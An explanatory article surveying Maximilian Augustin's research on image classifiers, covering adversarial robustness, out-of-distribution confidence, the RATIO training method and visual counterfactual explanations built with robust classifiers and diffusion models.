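# Maximilian Augustin's research on robustness, out-of-distribution awareness and explainable image classifiers

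## Augustin's work and the problem it addresses

Maximilian Augustin is a machine learning researcher whose papers deal mostly with image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. He wrote most of them at the University of Tübingen in Germany, in Matthias Hein's group. Even a very accurate classifier can switch its answer after a change too small to notice, or give a confident answer for a picture of something unfamiliar. When the answer is right, it is still hard to tell what in the picture produced it. Augustin and his co-authors treat these problems as connected. They argue that a classifier is more reliable if it resists tiny malicious changes and has low confidence on unfamiliar images, and that people can also explain such a classifier's decisions by showing how an image would have to change for the decision to change.

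### Career and main papers

Hein holds the Bosch endowed professorship of machine learning, according to the University of Tübingen's page *Matthias Hein*. His group says on the university's site that its mission is to build methods that are robust, that "correctly specify their domain and their uncertainty", and that people can interpret. Augustin left the group in 2025 and is now at the French AI company Mistral, according to the list of former members on the university's page *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein*. The move probably happened in the first half of that year, since *Magistral*, a Mistral report from June (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), already lists Augustin as a contributor.

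His 2026 publications are of the same kind. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of small language models that also accept images, and *Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that steers robots using a single camera. Both list Augustin among many contributors without indicating what he did. A search found no doctoral thesis by him, and the *Maximilian Augustin* page in the CSAuthors database lists none among its 16 entries, which date from 2017 to July 2025.

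The earliest of those entries concern the reverse-engineering of black-box networks. The papers that matter here begin in 2020:

- Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, introduced RATIO, a way of training a single classifier to be robust and also unsure about unfamiliar images.
- In 2022 Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used an image generator to explain the decisions of classifiers that need not be robust.
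- Neuhaus, Augustin, Boreiko and Hein wrote *Spurious Features Everywhere*, a search for misleading cues in image classifiers, which the University of Tübingen group announced as accepted at a 2023 conference.
- Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024), in *DiG-IN*, turned guided image generation into a tool for comparing and debugging classifiers.
- Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for images in which vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, report objects that are not there.

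Two further papers from 2022, on sparse counterfactuals and on methods for detecting unfamiliar images, belong to the same line.

All of this is joint work, so the argument connecting the papers is an interpretation of what several people wrote together. No public statement of Augustin's own on AI safety turned up, though one may exist. The closest is a post for lay readers about the 2022 diffusion paper, written as "we" on the blog Machine Learning for Science. It describes the opacity of deep learning as a major obstacle to its use in safety-critical fields such as healthcare. In these papers, safety mostly means whether an institution such as a hospital can rely on a classifier it uses.

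### Three failures of an ordinary classifier

The 2020 paper aims to fix all three failures together and measures how severe they are in an ordinary classifier. Much of the testing uses CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A neural network uses these numbers to compute one score per class, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier's confidence in a class is the probability it assigns to that class. Where no class is named, confidence refers to the predicted class. The ordinary classifier in the paper named the right class for 96.2% of the test images, which leaves little room for improvement in accuracy.

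An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person sees the same thing, but the classifier changes its answer. Augustin and colleagues measure the size of the change by the l2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the old and new pixel values. The attacker may pick any image whose l2 distance from the original is at most some radius ε. For CIFAR10, where each image has 3,072 values, the main radius is 0.5. An attacker who spreads this change evenly moves each value by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009. That is 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, too little for anyone to notice. The attacker may instead shift one colour value of one pixel by half its range, but the picture still shows the same thing. For larger photographs they use a radius of 3.5, which at the usual 224 × 224 pixels also comes to about 0.009 per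 value when spread evenly.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right even when an attacker replaces each one with the worst image within the radius. For the ordinary CIFAR10 classifier it was 0.0%. Nobody can try every image within the radius, so the authors ran Auto-Attack, a set of four attack algorithms. These attacks may miss some adversarial examples, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, though this doesn't affect a result of zero because accuracy can't be any lower.

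Attacks succeed so easily partly because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a class score responds to each of the 3,072 values at the same rate *s*, rising with some and falling with others. Shifting one value by 0.009 changes the score by only 0.009*s*, which is negligible. But an attacker who shifts every value by that amount, each in the direction that helps the attack, changes the score by about 28*s*, as much as moving 28 values across the full range from 0 to 1. Real networks are not this simple, but for such small shifts the approximation is often good enough for an attack.

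Classifiers fail on unfamiliar images for a different reason. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image is unlike the training data and typically shows none of the classes the classifier can choose from. A CIFAR10 classifier cannot output "none of these", because its ten probabilities must add up to 1. The best it can do with a photograph of a house number is to give every class 10%. The ordinary classifier's confidence averaged 62.0% on several collections of OOD images. On CIFAR100, where an even spread over the hundred classes would give each 1%, the average was 51.1%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf had proved in 2019 that ReLU networks, a very common type, give overconfident predictions far away from their training data. An operator therefore cannot rely on low confidence as the signal to call in a human, because the classifier is often confident about images it was not trained to classify.

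If nobody tampers with the images, the ordinary classifier's confidence ranks them well, which may matter more than its absolute level. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, drawn at random, it is more confident on the familiar one about 94% of the time, so an operator could set a confidence threshold for human review. But when a search within an l2 distance of 1.0 replaced the unfamiliar image with the version that had the highest confidence, the 94% fell to 1.6%. Small malicious changes can therefore raise the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar images as well as change its answers.

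A network's decisions are also hard to inspect, because each comes out of a very long calculation whose intermediate numbers mean nothing to a reader. The usual aid is a heatmap, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. According to the Machine Learning for Science post, a heatmap shows where the influence lay but not why that part led to the prediction, so an expert has to interpret the map. The post also gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs in which most dogs are in a forest and most cats are indoors. The classifier may learn the background and mistake a dog on a sofa for a cat, and high accuracy on similar photographs would not reveal the problem.

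### Why the search for an explanation returns noise

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed another form of explanation for automated decisions in general, with European data protection law in mind. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been somewhat higher. The person affected can use the explanation to understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to follow the internal calculation.

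A visual counterfactual explanation is a realistic image, close to the original, that the classifier assigns to a different, chosen class. The 2020 paper gives the example of asking how an X-ray would have to look for the diagnosis to change. Such an image explains the decision more directly than a heatmap does, because anyone can run the classifier on it and see that the predicted class has changed.

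The definition that Augustin and colleagues use is short. Given an image *x*, a target class *t* and a radius ε, find the image *z* that solves

maximise *p*ₜ(*z*) over all images *z* with ‖*z* − *x*‖₂ ≤ ε,

where *p*ₜ(*z*) is the classifier's confidence in class *t*. This is also exactly the problem of an attacker who wants the classifier to take *x* for a *t*. The authors in fact compute their counterfactuals with an attack algorithm, Auto-PGD, which they run for 500 steps. In outline, each step computes the gradient, meaning the rate at which the target class gains when each pixel value rises, then moves the image a little in the most favourable direction, and pulls it back whenever it has left the permitted radius. Finding the true maximum is computationally intractable in general, so the result is a good candidate with no guarantee that it is the best.

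The formula includes the classifier and a distance, but nothing in it requires *z* to look like a *t*. Whether the result counts as an explanation or an attack depends on what a person sees in it, and with an ordinary classifier a person sees noise. In the 2020 paper's example, confidence in the target class rises immediately, while only fine-grained speckle appears in the image. The speckled image fully meets the formal definition, but it shows only that the classifier is fragile. Wachter and colleagues had already devoted a section to adversarial perturbations in 2017, and in 2025 Augustin and colleagues still note that optimising pixels directly typically produces adversarial examples.

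One way to solve this is to use an image generator to restrict the search to realistic images. Another is to change the classifier so that the unrestricted search produces meaningful changes. In 2020 Augustin, Meinke and Hein chose the second approach because they wanted the classifier to learn which changes are meaningful without relying on a generator.

### The observation behind the work

A classifier is robust if its answers mostly stay the same under adversarial changes up to a stated size. The standard way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm looks for the worst small change to each image, and the network is then adjusted to keep its answer the same on the changed image. This training somewhat reduces accuracy on unchanged images.

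Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) visualized the gradients of both kinds of classifier in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that matter to human perception far more than those of ordinary networks did. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this effect to generate images, fill in missing regions, turn one kind of object into another and sharpen blurred pictures. They did all of this with one robust classifier per dataset, simply by increasing a class score step by step. The same search that produces speckle on an ordinary classifier therefore produces visible features of the target class on a robust one, if the radius is large enough.

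Researchers now call this property perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the pixel changes that most raise a class's score look to people like features of that class. A plausible reason is that adversarial training stops thousands of invisible changes from adding up to a new answer, so a search for that answer has to make more substantial changes. This is not a proof, because robustness up to a distance of 0.5 rules out a changed answer within that distance but doesn't constrain what a change of size 2 looks like. The evidence that larger changes tend to resemble the class comes from looking at them. The 2020 paper accordingly calls robustness a necessary requirement for visual counterfactuals, without claiming that it is sufficient.

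The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that claims about the human alignment of robust models rested largely on visualisations and had not been studied thoroughly. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly for aligned gradients and found that they became markedly more robust, so the connection runs in both directions. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured alignment instead of judging it by eye, using the perceptual similarity between a classifier's gradients and the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. On CIFAR10, this similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined. The measure is still a proxy for human judgement, but the result is evidence against the idea that more robustness always makes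 for better explanations.

The argument that Augustin and his co-authors built on this observation has three steps:

1. Robustness makes the search produce visible features. Once imperceptible changes no longer flip the answer, raising the confidence in a class tends to produce an image that shows something of the class.
2. Training on OOD images keeps confidence low until such features appear. Adversarial training does not achieve this by itself, since a robust classifier can still have high confidence on an unfamiliar image with no recognisable trace of the class.
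3. Explanations can then reveal what the classifier has learned. If confidence rises only together with visible features, the features in a counterfactual are the ones that drive the decision, including those that should not, such as flowers in place of a bee.

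## RATIO: one classifier trained for robustness and for doubt

RATIO stands for "robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution". The in-distribution is the kind of image the classifier should handle, and the out-distribution is everything else. Augustin and colleagues combined two existing methods. Adversarial training keeps the classifier's answers stable on known classes, and ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) keeps its confidence low around unfamiliar images.

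### Building the objective

All the methods involved minimise the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction lies from the desired answer:

*L*(*p*, *p̂*) = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log *p̂*ⱼ

Here *p* is the desired probability distribution over the *K* classes, *p̂* is the distribution the classifier outputs, and the sum runs over the classes. (The paper omits the minus sign, but minimising the formula only makes sense with one.) For a labelled photograph, the desired distribution **e***ᵧ* assigns 1 to the correct class *y* and 0 to every other class. The loss is then −log of the confidence in the correct class, or about 0.01 at 99% confidence and 4.6 at 1%.

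Adversarial training applies this loss to the worst nearby version of each image instead of the image itself:

minimise over *f*: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ∼ in [ max over ‖*z* − *x*‖₂ ≤ εᵢ of *L*(**e***ᵧ*, *p̂*(*z*)) ]

Here *f* is the classifier, E is the average over labelled training images, and εᵢ is the largest permitted change. The inner maximum is the attack, which training approximates with seven gradient steps.

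This formula doesn't address unfamiliar images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich had proposed a remedy, called outlier exposure, in 2019. It adds a large collection of miscellaneous images to the training data and trains the classifier to assign each class a probability of 1/*K* on them. With ten classes, the loss on such an image is lowest, at 2.30, when the classifier spreads its probability evenly. If it puts 99% on one class and spreads the rest evenly, the loss is 6.12.

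Outlier exposure, however, trains the classifier to have low confidence only on the unfamiliar pictures themselves, and a small change to one of them can make it confident again. ACET, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf introduced in 2019, addresses this by searching near each unfamiliar picture for the version with the highest loss and training the classifier to spread its probability evenly across the classes there. On pictures from the known classes, ACET uses ordinary training.

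RATIO runs both searches:

minimise over *f*: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ∼ in [ max over ‖*z* − *x*‖₂ ≤ εᵢ of *L*(**e***ᵧ*, *p̂*(*z*)) ] + λ Eₓ ∼ out [ max over ‖*z* − *x*‖₂ ≤ εₒ of *L*(**1**/*K*, *p̂*(*z*)) ]

In the second term, **1**/*K* is the uniform distribution over the *K* classes, and εₒ is the radius of the search around unfamiliar images. The weight λ corresponds to how often unfamiliar images appear in use relative to familiar ones. For CIFAR10, each training step used 128 images of each kind. The radius εₒ was 1.0, and the two versions, RATIO-0.25 and RATIO-0.5, are named after their values of εᵢ. The unfamiliar images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which stood in for all natural images.

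### Results on CIFAR10

The table gives percentages for the version the authors recommend, RATIO-0.25, and for the methods it builds on.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (radius 0.5) | OOD detection (AUC) | Worst-case OOD detection (AUC, radius 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| Adversarial training at 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
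| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |

The ordinary classifier's fall from 94% to 1.6% is in AUC (area under the ROC curve), which measures how often a classifier is more confident on a randomly chosen familiar image than on a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing would score 50%, so a lower score in the worst-case column means that the classifier is usually more confident on manipulated unfamiliar images than on genuine familiar ones. Outlier exposure has the highest score in the table when no attacker manipulates the unfamiliar images, but nearly the lowest when one does.

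RATIO-0.25 comes close to the best figure in every column, but the comparison with adversarial training slightly favors it because the two classifiers were trained at different radii. When both are trained at radius 0.25, adversarial training has slightly higher clean accuracy (94.0% against RATIO's 93.5%) but lower robust accuracy (65.0% against 70.5%). At 0.5, RATIO leads by 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 2.9 in robust accuracy. RATIO is therefore somewhat more robust at roughly equal clean accuracy, and much better at worst-case OOD detection.

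The ACET row also requires caution. ACET training failed on the larger network that the other methods used, producing a classifier whose confidence was close to 10% even on ordinary CIFAR10 photographs. ACET was therefore trained on a smaller network with a shorter schedule. RATIO did not have this problem, perhaps because the attacks on known classes stabilise the training.

The robustness figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, RATIO-0.5's 73.3% accuracy under attack was the best published result for l2 changes of 0.5. Much of the field instead measures robustness by letting the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 (the l∞ distance). RATIO-0.5 was not trained against such attacks and kept 37.7% accuracy under them. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) list a 2023 network at 71.07%, and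 they still consider neural networks nowhere near as robust as human vision.

### Why unfamiliar images help with familiar ones

Surprisingly, training a classifier to have low confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) images also improves its accuracy under attack on CIFAR10. Augustin and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that training on attacked OOD images makes the network's confidence less sensitive to meaningless changes, and this carries over to the known classes. As evidence, ACET reaches 52.3% robust accuracy without training on any attacked CIFAR10 images. The second is that RATIO overfits less because it trains on more images. Adversarial training tends to lose robustness on new images towards the end of training, whereas RATIO is most robust at the end.

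The extra images alone can't fully explain RATIO's gain in robust accuracy over adversarial training, since outlier exposure uses the same collection and has no robustness at all. But the experiments don't include adversarial training on the known classes plus *unattacked* OOD images, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the second attack and how much from more varied data.

### Low confidence as a call for human help

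Augustin and his coauthors justify the second term on practical grounds, since low confidence on unfamiliar images can trigger human intervention in safety-critical systems. RATIO-0.25 lowers the average confidence on OOD images to 33.9%, from 62.0% for the ordinary classifier. That is still well above the ideal of 10%, though it may matter more that the classifier gives familiar images higher confidence than unfamiliar ones.

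How well the ranking withstands an attack depends on the type of unfamiliar image. The 84.3 in the table is an average over six collections. RATIO-0.25 scores 99.8 on the collection of random noise. It scores 73.0 on photographs from CIFAR100, which are much more like CIFAR10, so a doctored CIFAR100 photograph would still rank above a genuine CIFAR10 one in more than a quarter of pairs.

Training for doubt also makes the classifier underconfident on familiar images. Before any correction, the confidence of RATIO-0.25 differed from its accuracy by 26.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.8 for the ordinary classifier. Dividing all class scores by a constant reduced RATIO-0.25's gap to 2.7 points on the test images without changing the predicted classes.

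RATIO did considerably worse when CIFAR100 supplied the known classes. Clean accuracy fell from the ordinary classifier's 81.5% to 74.4%, and robust accuracy was 42.4%, slightly below the 43.2% of adversarial training at 0.5. Worst-case detection reached only 54.5, against 29.9 for adversarial training. With CIFAR10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, it was 28.9, hardly better than adversarial training's 27.3. Even with no attacker, RATIO detected these photographs less well than the ordinary classifier, at 73.2 against 81.1. Augustin and his co-authors exempt CIFAR100 from their statement that RATIO-0.25 has no clear failure. The CIFAR100 case is the more relevant one for a hospital, because the unfamiliar scans it receives will look a lot like the familiar ones.

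Like the robust accuracies, the worst-case AUCs are only upper limits. The 2020 paper describes provable guarantees as the ideal for safety-critical use, but still an open problem. A later Tübingen dissertation, *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023), develops two kinds of guarantee and combines them in its final chapter. The first is easy to train but covers only special types of change and very easily recognised unfamiliar data. The second covers more common attacks and harder data, but restricts the network's design and so its accuracy. The dissertation also shows that several seemingly different OOD detection methods estimate the same underlying quantities, a subject Augustin worked on with Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein in 2022.

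### Does RATIO improve explainability?

According to the 2020 paper's title, robustness on both in- and out-of-distribution images "improves explainability". The paper tests this claim by assessing the quality of visual counterfactuals. A counterfactual can also target the class the classifier already predicts, in which case the image shows what would make the classifier even more confident.

A robust classifier produces visibly better counterfactuals than an ordinary one. It adds pointed ears when the target class is cat and antlers when it is deer, starting at an l2 distance of about 1.0. But Augustin and colleagues found that on CIFAR10, adversarial training at 0.5 produced counterfactuals about as good as those of RATIO-0.25. On this dataset, then, robustness on the known classes accounts for most of the quality of the counterfactuals, and the OOD term adds little.

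The methods did differ on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Adversarial training at 0.25 produced digits with many artefacts, while RATIO-0.25 produced cleaner ones at nearly the same robust accuracy (64.8% against 63.0%). The authors conclude that robustness on OOD images improves the generated pictures. But adversarial training at 0.5 also produced good digits, so stronger adversarial training could give the same improvement, though with clean accuracy 2.4 points lower than RATIO-0.25's.

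RATIO's clearest gain came when the search started from an unfamiliar image. In one CIFAR10 example, the adversarially trained classifier gives a picture a 26% chance of being a truck. A change of size 0.5 raises this to 84%, and a change of 1.0 raises it to 99%, before strong truck features are visible. On the same picture, RATIO-0.25 starts at 13% for "cat", reaches 34% after a change of 1.0 and passes 90% only at 2.0. In an SVHN example, the classifier adversarially trained at 0.25 assigns 99% confidence to "2" for an unaltered unfamiliar picture, while RATIO-0.25 assigns it 10%. Averages over many OOD images show the same pattern. By the argument about explanations, confidence should rise only together with visible features, and RATIO comes closer to this.

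The evidence for the quality of the pictures is visual inspection. To avoid picking favourable cases, Augustin and his co-authors show 48 images drawn at random from the 70 CIFAR10 test images that every classifier got wrong. They did not have a panel of people rate the results, and they report no numerical measure of realism.

Augustin and his co-authors also report failures. RATIO's confidence can flip from 0 to 1 between "car" and "truck" while a person sees little difference. Sometimes RATIO becomes highly confident with almost no visible features of the class. On larger photographs, new features often lie half-transparently over the old picture, or several dog heads appear instead of one. On CIFAR100, the classes girl, woman, boy and man came out especially distorted. Augustin and his co-authors suspect this is because the OOD collection contains many people, and training for doubt around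 those pictures may have damaged what the classifier learned about people. If they are right, the second term can make explanations worse for any class that also appears in the OOD data.

One of the listed failures is arguably a success as an explanation. When an image was changed to look more like "fish" to a RATIO classifier, a person appeared in it, because training photographs of fish often show the angler with the catch. The result is useless as a picture of a fish, but it reveals that the classifier associates people with fish, which it should not.

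### A test against marked lesions

In 2022, several members of the Tübingen circle tested part of the claim quantitatively. In *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues, including Hein but not Augustin, trained classifiers to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. Annotators had outlined the lesions pixel by pixel in some of the photographs, so the researchers could check whether the explanations pointed to the diseased areas.

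They turned each counterfactual into a map of the pixels that had changed most, and computed two established kinds of heatmap for comparison. They scored each map by its overlap with the lesions, meaning the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. On 41 photographs, the average overlap was 0.07 to 0.09 for the ordinary classifier and 0.12 to 0.15 for a robust one. Robustness raised the overlap for every kind of explanation by roughly half or more, though most of each map still missed the lesions. Counterfactuals were no better than heatmaps at locating the disease, scoring 0.12 to 0.13 for the robust classifier against 0.14 and 0.15 for the heatmaps. Their advantage is that they show what the classifier associates with a diseased or a healthy eye. But they could mislead here too, because the search often made an eye "healthy" by painting blood vessels over the lesions.

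In this setting, robustness lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 78.4%, which the authors call unacceptable in a clinic. They therefore averaged the probabilities of the ordinary and the robust classifier. The pair reached 89.7% accuracy and kept the better overlap scores, but for changes of size 0.1 its robust accuracy was just 19.4%, against 66.6% for the robust classifier alone. This makes it unclear which classifier's decision the pictures explain. A nearly invisible change is enough to alter the ordinary classifier's prediction, so the visible changes probably serve mainly to alter the robust one's, while the pair's accuracy comes mainly from the ordinary classifier.

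The study supports the link between robustness and better explanations with a measurement that does not rely on subjective judgment. It does not test RATIO's second term, because none of its classifiers was trained on OOD images.

### Why robustness and readable gradients go together

Adversarial training does not explicitly optimize for readable gradients, and researchers still disagree about why it produces them. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomized smoothing also produces readable gradients. This method makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of an image.

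The most developed explanation is geometric. Hardly any arrangements of pixel values look like photographs, and those that do lie close to a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. A small step along the surface leads to another plausible photograph, while a step away from it adds something like noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* proves that, for very small random changes, a classifier's gradient lies along the surface exactly to the extent that the classifier ignores steps away from it. The proof is short because a gradient, by definition, shows which changes the classifier reacts to.

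The paper proposes an explanation for why adversarial training, which penalises sensitivity in every direction alike, suppresses sensitivity to noise in particular. The classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog, but it needs none away from the surface, so training removes that sensitivity first. Experiments on CIFAR10 fit this explanation. As training put more weight on robustness, the networks reacted less and less to changes off the surface, while their reaction to changes along it stayed about constant. Beyond a certain point that reaction weakened too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The paper acknowledges that it has no rigorous proof of this explanation.

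Their theory also limits what we can infer from readable gradients. The gradients of an ideal classifier highlight whatever in the image carries information about the class. If the background is informative, as it can be in large datasets with many classes, the gradients will highlight it too.

If ignoring noise is the common cause, that would also explain why Ganz and colleagues gained robustness by training for sensible gradients. They added a term to ordinary training that rewards gradients for pointing in a sensible direction, and used no attacked images. On CIFAR10 their best version kept 55.4% accuracy under l2 attacks of size 0.5, compared with 60.8% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 78.6% against 86.8%. In a much cruder version, the gradient for each class only had to point towards one arbitrary training image of that class, and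 the classifier still reached 46.6% under attack. Such a direction hardly describes how people see, so the result suggests that much of the robustness comes from gradients that avoid noise, and only some of it from their resemblance to human perception.

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited width and vanishing attack size. They prove that adversarial training then selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances simplicity against small gradients. The type of attack determines how gradient size is measured. For l∞ attacks, the measure is the sum of the absolute values, which favours sparse gradients (zero at most pixels) and therefore cleaner heatmaps. For the l2 attacks used in RATIO, it is the l2 length, which does not favour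 sparse gradients. The theorem therefore does not explain why the gradients of Augustin's classifiers are readable, and a sparse gradient need not be recognisable anyway.

Salvatore and colleagues sampled the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, starting from random noise and raising the confidence step by step. For an ordinary CIFAR10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. Because nearly all of image space counts as "cat", some "cat" is always close by, which would explain why attacks succeed so easily. For the most robust networks, the number was about 250. Only these networks and the next most robust ones produced a few recognisable dogs, horses and deer. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy under l∞ attacks produced only noise.

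RATIO-0.25 is even less robust by that measure, at 29.2%, yet its counterfactuals show ears and antlers. This is surely partly because its search starts from a real photograph and must stay close to it. The second term of its training objective may also contribute, since it directly shrinks the set of images that receive high confidence. The study did not test that possibility, because its 18 networks came from a standard robustness leaderboard.

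Readable gradients can also put private training data at risk. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a trained network to reconstruct what its training data looked like, such as a person's face. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites experiments in which networks became more vulnerable to inversion as their gradients aligned better with the manifold. In its own examples, the gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers trace the eyes, nose and mouth. The same property could therefore endanger the privacy of patients' images at a hospital that wants to explain its classifier with counterfactuals.

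## Visual counterfactuals: from robust classifiers to diffusion models

RATIO's counterfactuals often looked unnatural on larger photographs. Augustin and his co-authors published three more methods between 2022 and 2024, each of which removed a limitation of the previous one. The images became more realistic, but the classifier being explained had less and less influence on their content, so it became harder to tell what they explain.

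### Sparse counterfactuals

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, traced one weakness to the fixed l2 budget for changes in RATIO's counterfactuals. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the search spreads this budget over the whole picture and alters the background along with the object. The l1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences, has the opposite fault. With the target "dung beetle", it produced isolated pixels in extreme, unnatural colours. The authors chose a distance in between:

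‖*x* − *y*‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*), with *p* = 1.5

The exponent *p* determines how a small step distributes change across the pixels. If the target score rises at the rate *g*ᵢ when pixel value *i* rises, and we ignore the limits on pixel values, the most effective step within the budget changes each value in proportion to |*g*ᵢ|^(1/(*p*−1)). For *p* = 2 this is |*g*ᵢ|, so a background pixel with a tenth of the strongest pixel's influence gets a tenth of its change, and thousands of such pixels visibly alter the background. For *p* = 1.5 it is |*g*ᵢ|², so the same pixel gets only a hundredth. As *p* approaches 1, the whole budget goes to the strongest pixel.

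The new distance needed a new search algorithm because Auto-PGD, the attack used for the earlier counterfactuals, pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted radius, and there is no efficient way to do this for l1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe method, which finds the best permitted image according to the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. Every image on the straight line between two permitted images is also permitted, so the search never leaves the radius.

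Eighteen machine learning researchers, none of whom worked on counterfactuals, compared the results for 94 target images. Even with l1.5, the best distance, they called only 38.2% of the images realistic, against 33.8% for l2 and 23.5% for l1. They found the changes subtle yet understandable in 49.1% of the l1.5 images and 41.5% of the l2 images, and saw meaningful features of the target class in 63.1% and 64.0%. The reported p-value for the difference in realism between l1.5 and l2 is 0.02, but the test seems to treat every rating as independent although the same 18 people gave them all, so the evidence is probably weaker than that.

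A more serious limitation is that the method still works only for robust classifiers. The robust classifier in the study correctly classified 57.5% of ImageNet test images, whereas an ordinary network that Augustin and colleagues examined in 2024 reached 90.05%. The method therefore could not explain the more accurate classifiers that most people would prefer to use.

### Guiding a diffusion model

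Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), also from 2022, were meant to work for any ImageNet classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. Augustin and colleagues let the classifier steer this process:

1. They add noise to the original photograph, but only up to step 100 of 200. The rough layout survives and the details disappear, so the generator has room to draw new ones.
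2. At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates what the clean image will look like. The classifier receives this estimate, because an ordinary classifier has not learned to read noisy images.
3. They compute the direction that most raises the target class's log-confidence and the direction that most increases the l1 distance from the original.
4. They shift the next denoising step towards the target class and back towards the original, and repeat until the noise is gone.

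The shift is proportional to

0.1 · *g*_class/‖*g*_class‖₂ − 0.15 · *g*_dist/‖*g*_dist‖₂,

where *g*_class and *g*_dist are the two directions from step 3. Dividing each by its length means that the weights 0.1 and 0.15 have the same effect for every image and classifier. Blended Diffusion, an earlier image-editing method that the authors adapted for comparison, needed new weights for each image.

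Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model trained on ImageNet images without class labels, so that every feature of the target class would have to come from the classifier.

"Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations" (DVCE) measures realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. A method that changes nothing can score well on FID, so the paper divides the classes into two groups, turns images from each group into classes from the other, and compares the results with real photographs of the target group. Unaltered originals scored 41.5, sparse counterfactuals 25.6 and DVCE 17.6. DVCE also changed the images more, with an average l2 distance of 48, compared with 26 for sparse counterfactuals.

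In a study, 20 participants saw meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of the DVCE images and 48.4% of the sparse ones. They rated the sparse images as subtle slightly more often (50.6% against 45.0%). Blended Diffusion got the highest rating for realism (52.2% against 34.7% for DVCE), partly because it sometimes left the picture almost unchanged, so realism alone is a poor measure of an explanation.

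Both comparisons used the robust classifier because the sparse method works only with robust classifiers. They show that a diffusion model improves the images, but they do not test whether DVCE can explain ordinary classifiers, which is its main aim.

### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

The four steps are not enough for an ordinary classifier. When Augustin and colleagues tried them on a Swin transformer, a modern and accurate network, the pictures hardly changed. Even when the classifier receives a denoised image, its gradient is mostly noise.

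Their remedy, cone projection, brings in a second classifier that is robust. Let *v* be the gradient of the classifier to be explained and *w* the gradient of the robust one. The cone contains all directions within 30° of *v*. If *w* lies inside the cone, the method uses *w* itself. Otherwise it uses the edge of the cone on the side of *w*:

*u* = cos 30° · *v*/‖*v*‖ + sin 30° · *w*⊥/‖*w*⊥‖,

where *w*⊥ is the part of *w* at right angles to *v*. If the two gradients are themselves at right angles, the unit direction *u* is 0.87 of the explained classifier's direction plus 0.5 of the robust one's. A small step along *u* still raises the explained classifier's score, at 87% of the fastest possible rate.

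The paper states that the projected direction always raises this score, but the printed formula guarantees this only when the gradients are less than 120° apart. The formula multiplies *u* by a factor proportional to cos(θ − 30°), where θ is the angle between the gradients. Beyond 120° this factor is negative and the step goes the wrong way. The flaw probably matters little in practice, because two directions in a space of almost 200,000 pixel values tend to be nearly perpendicular.

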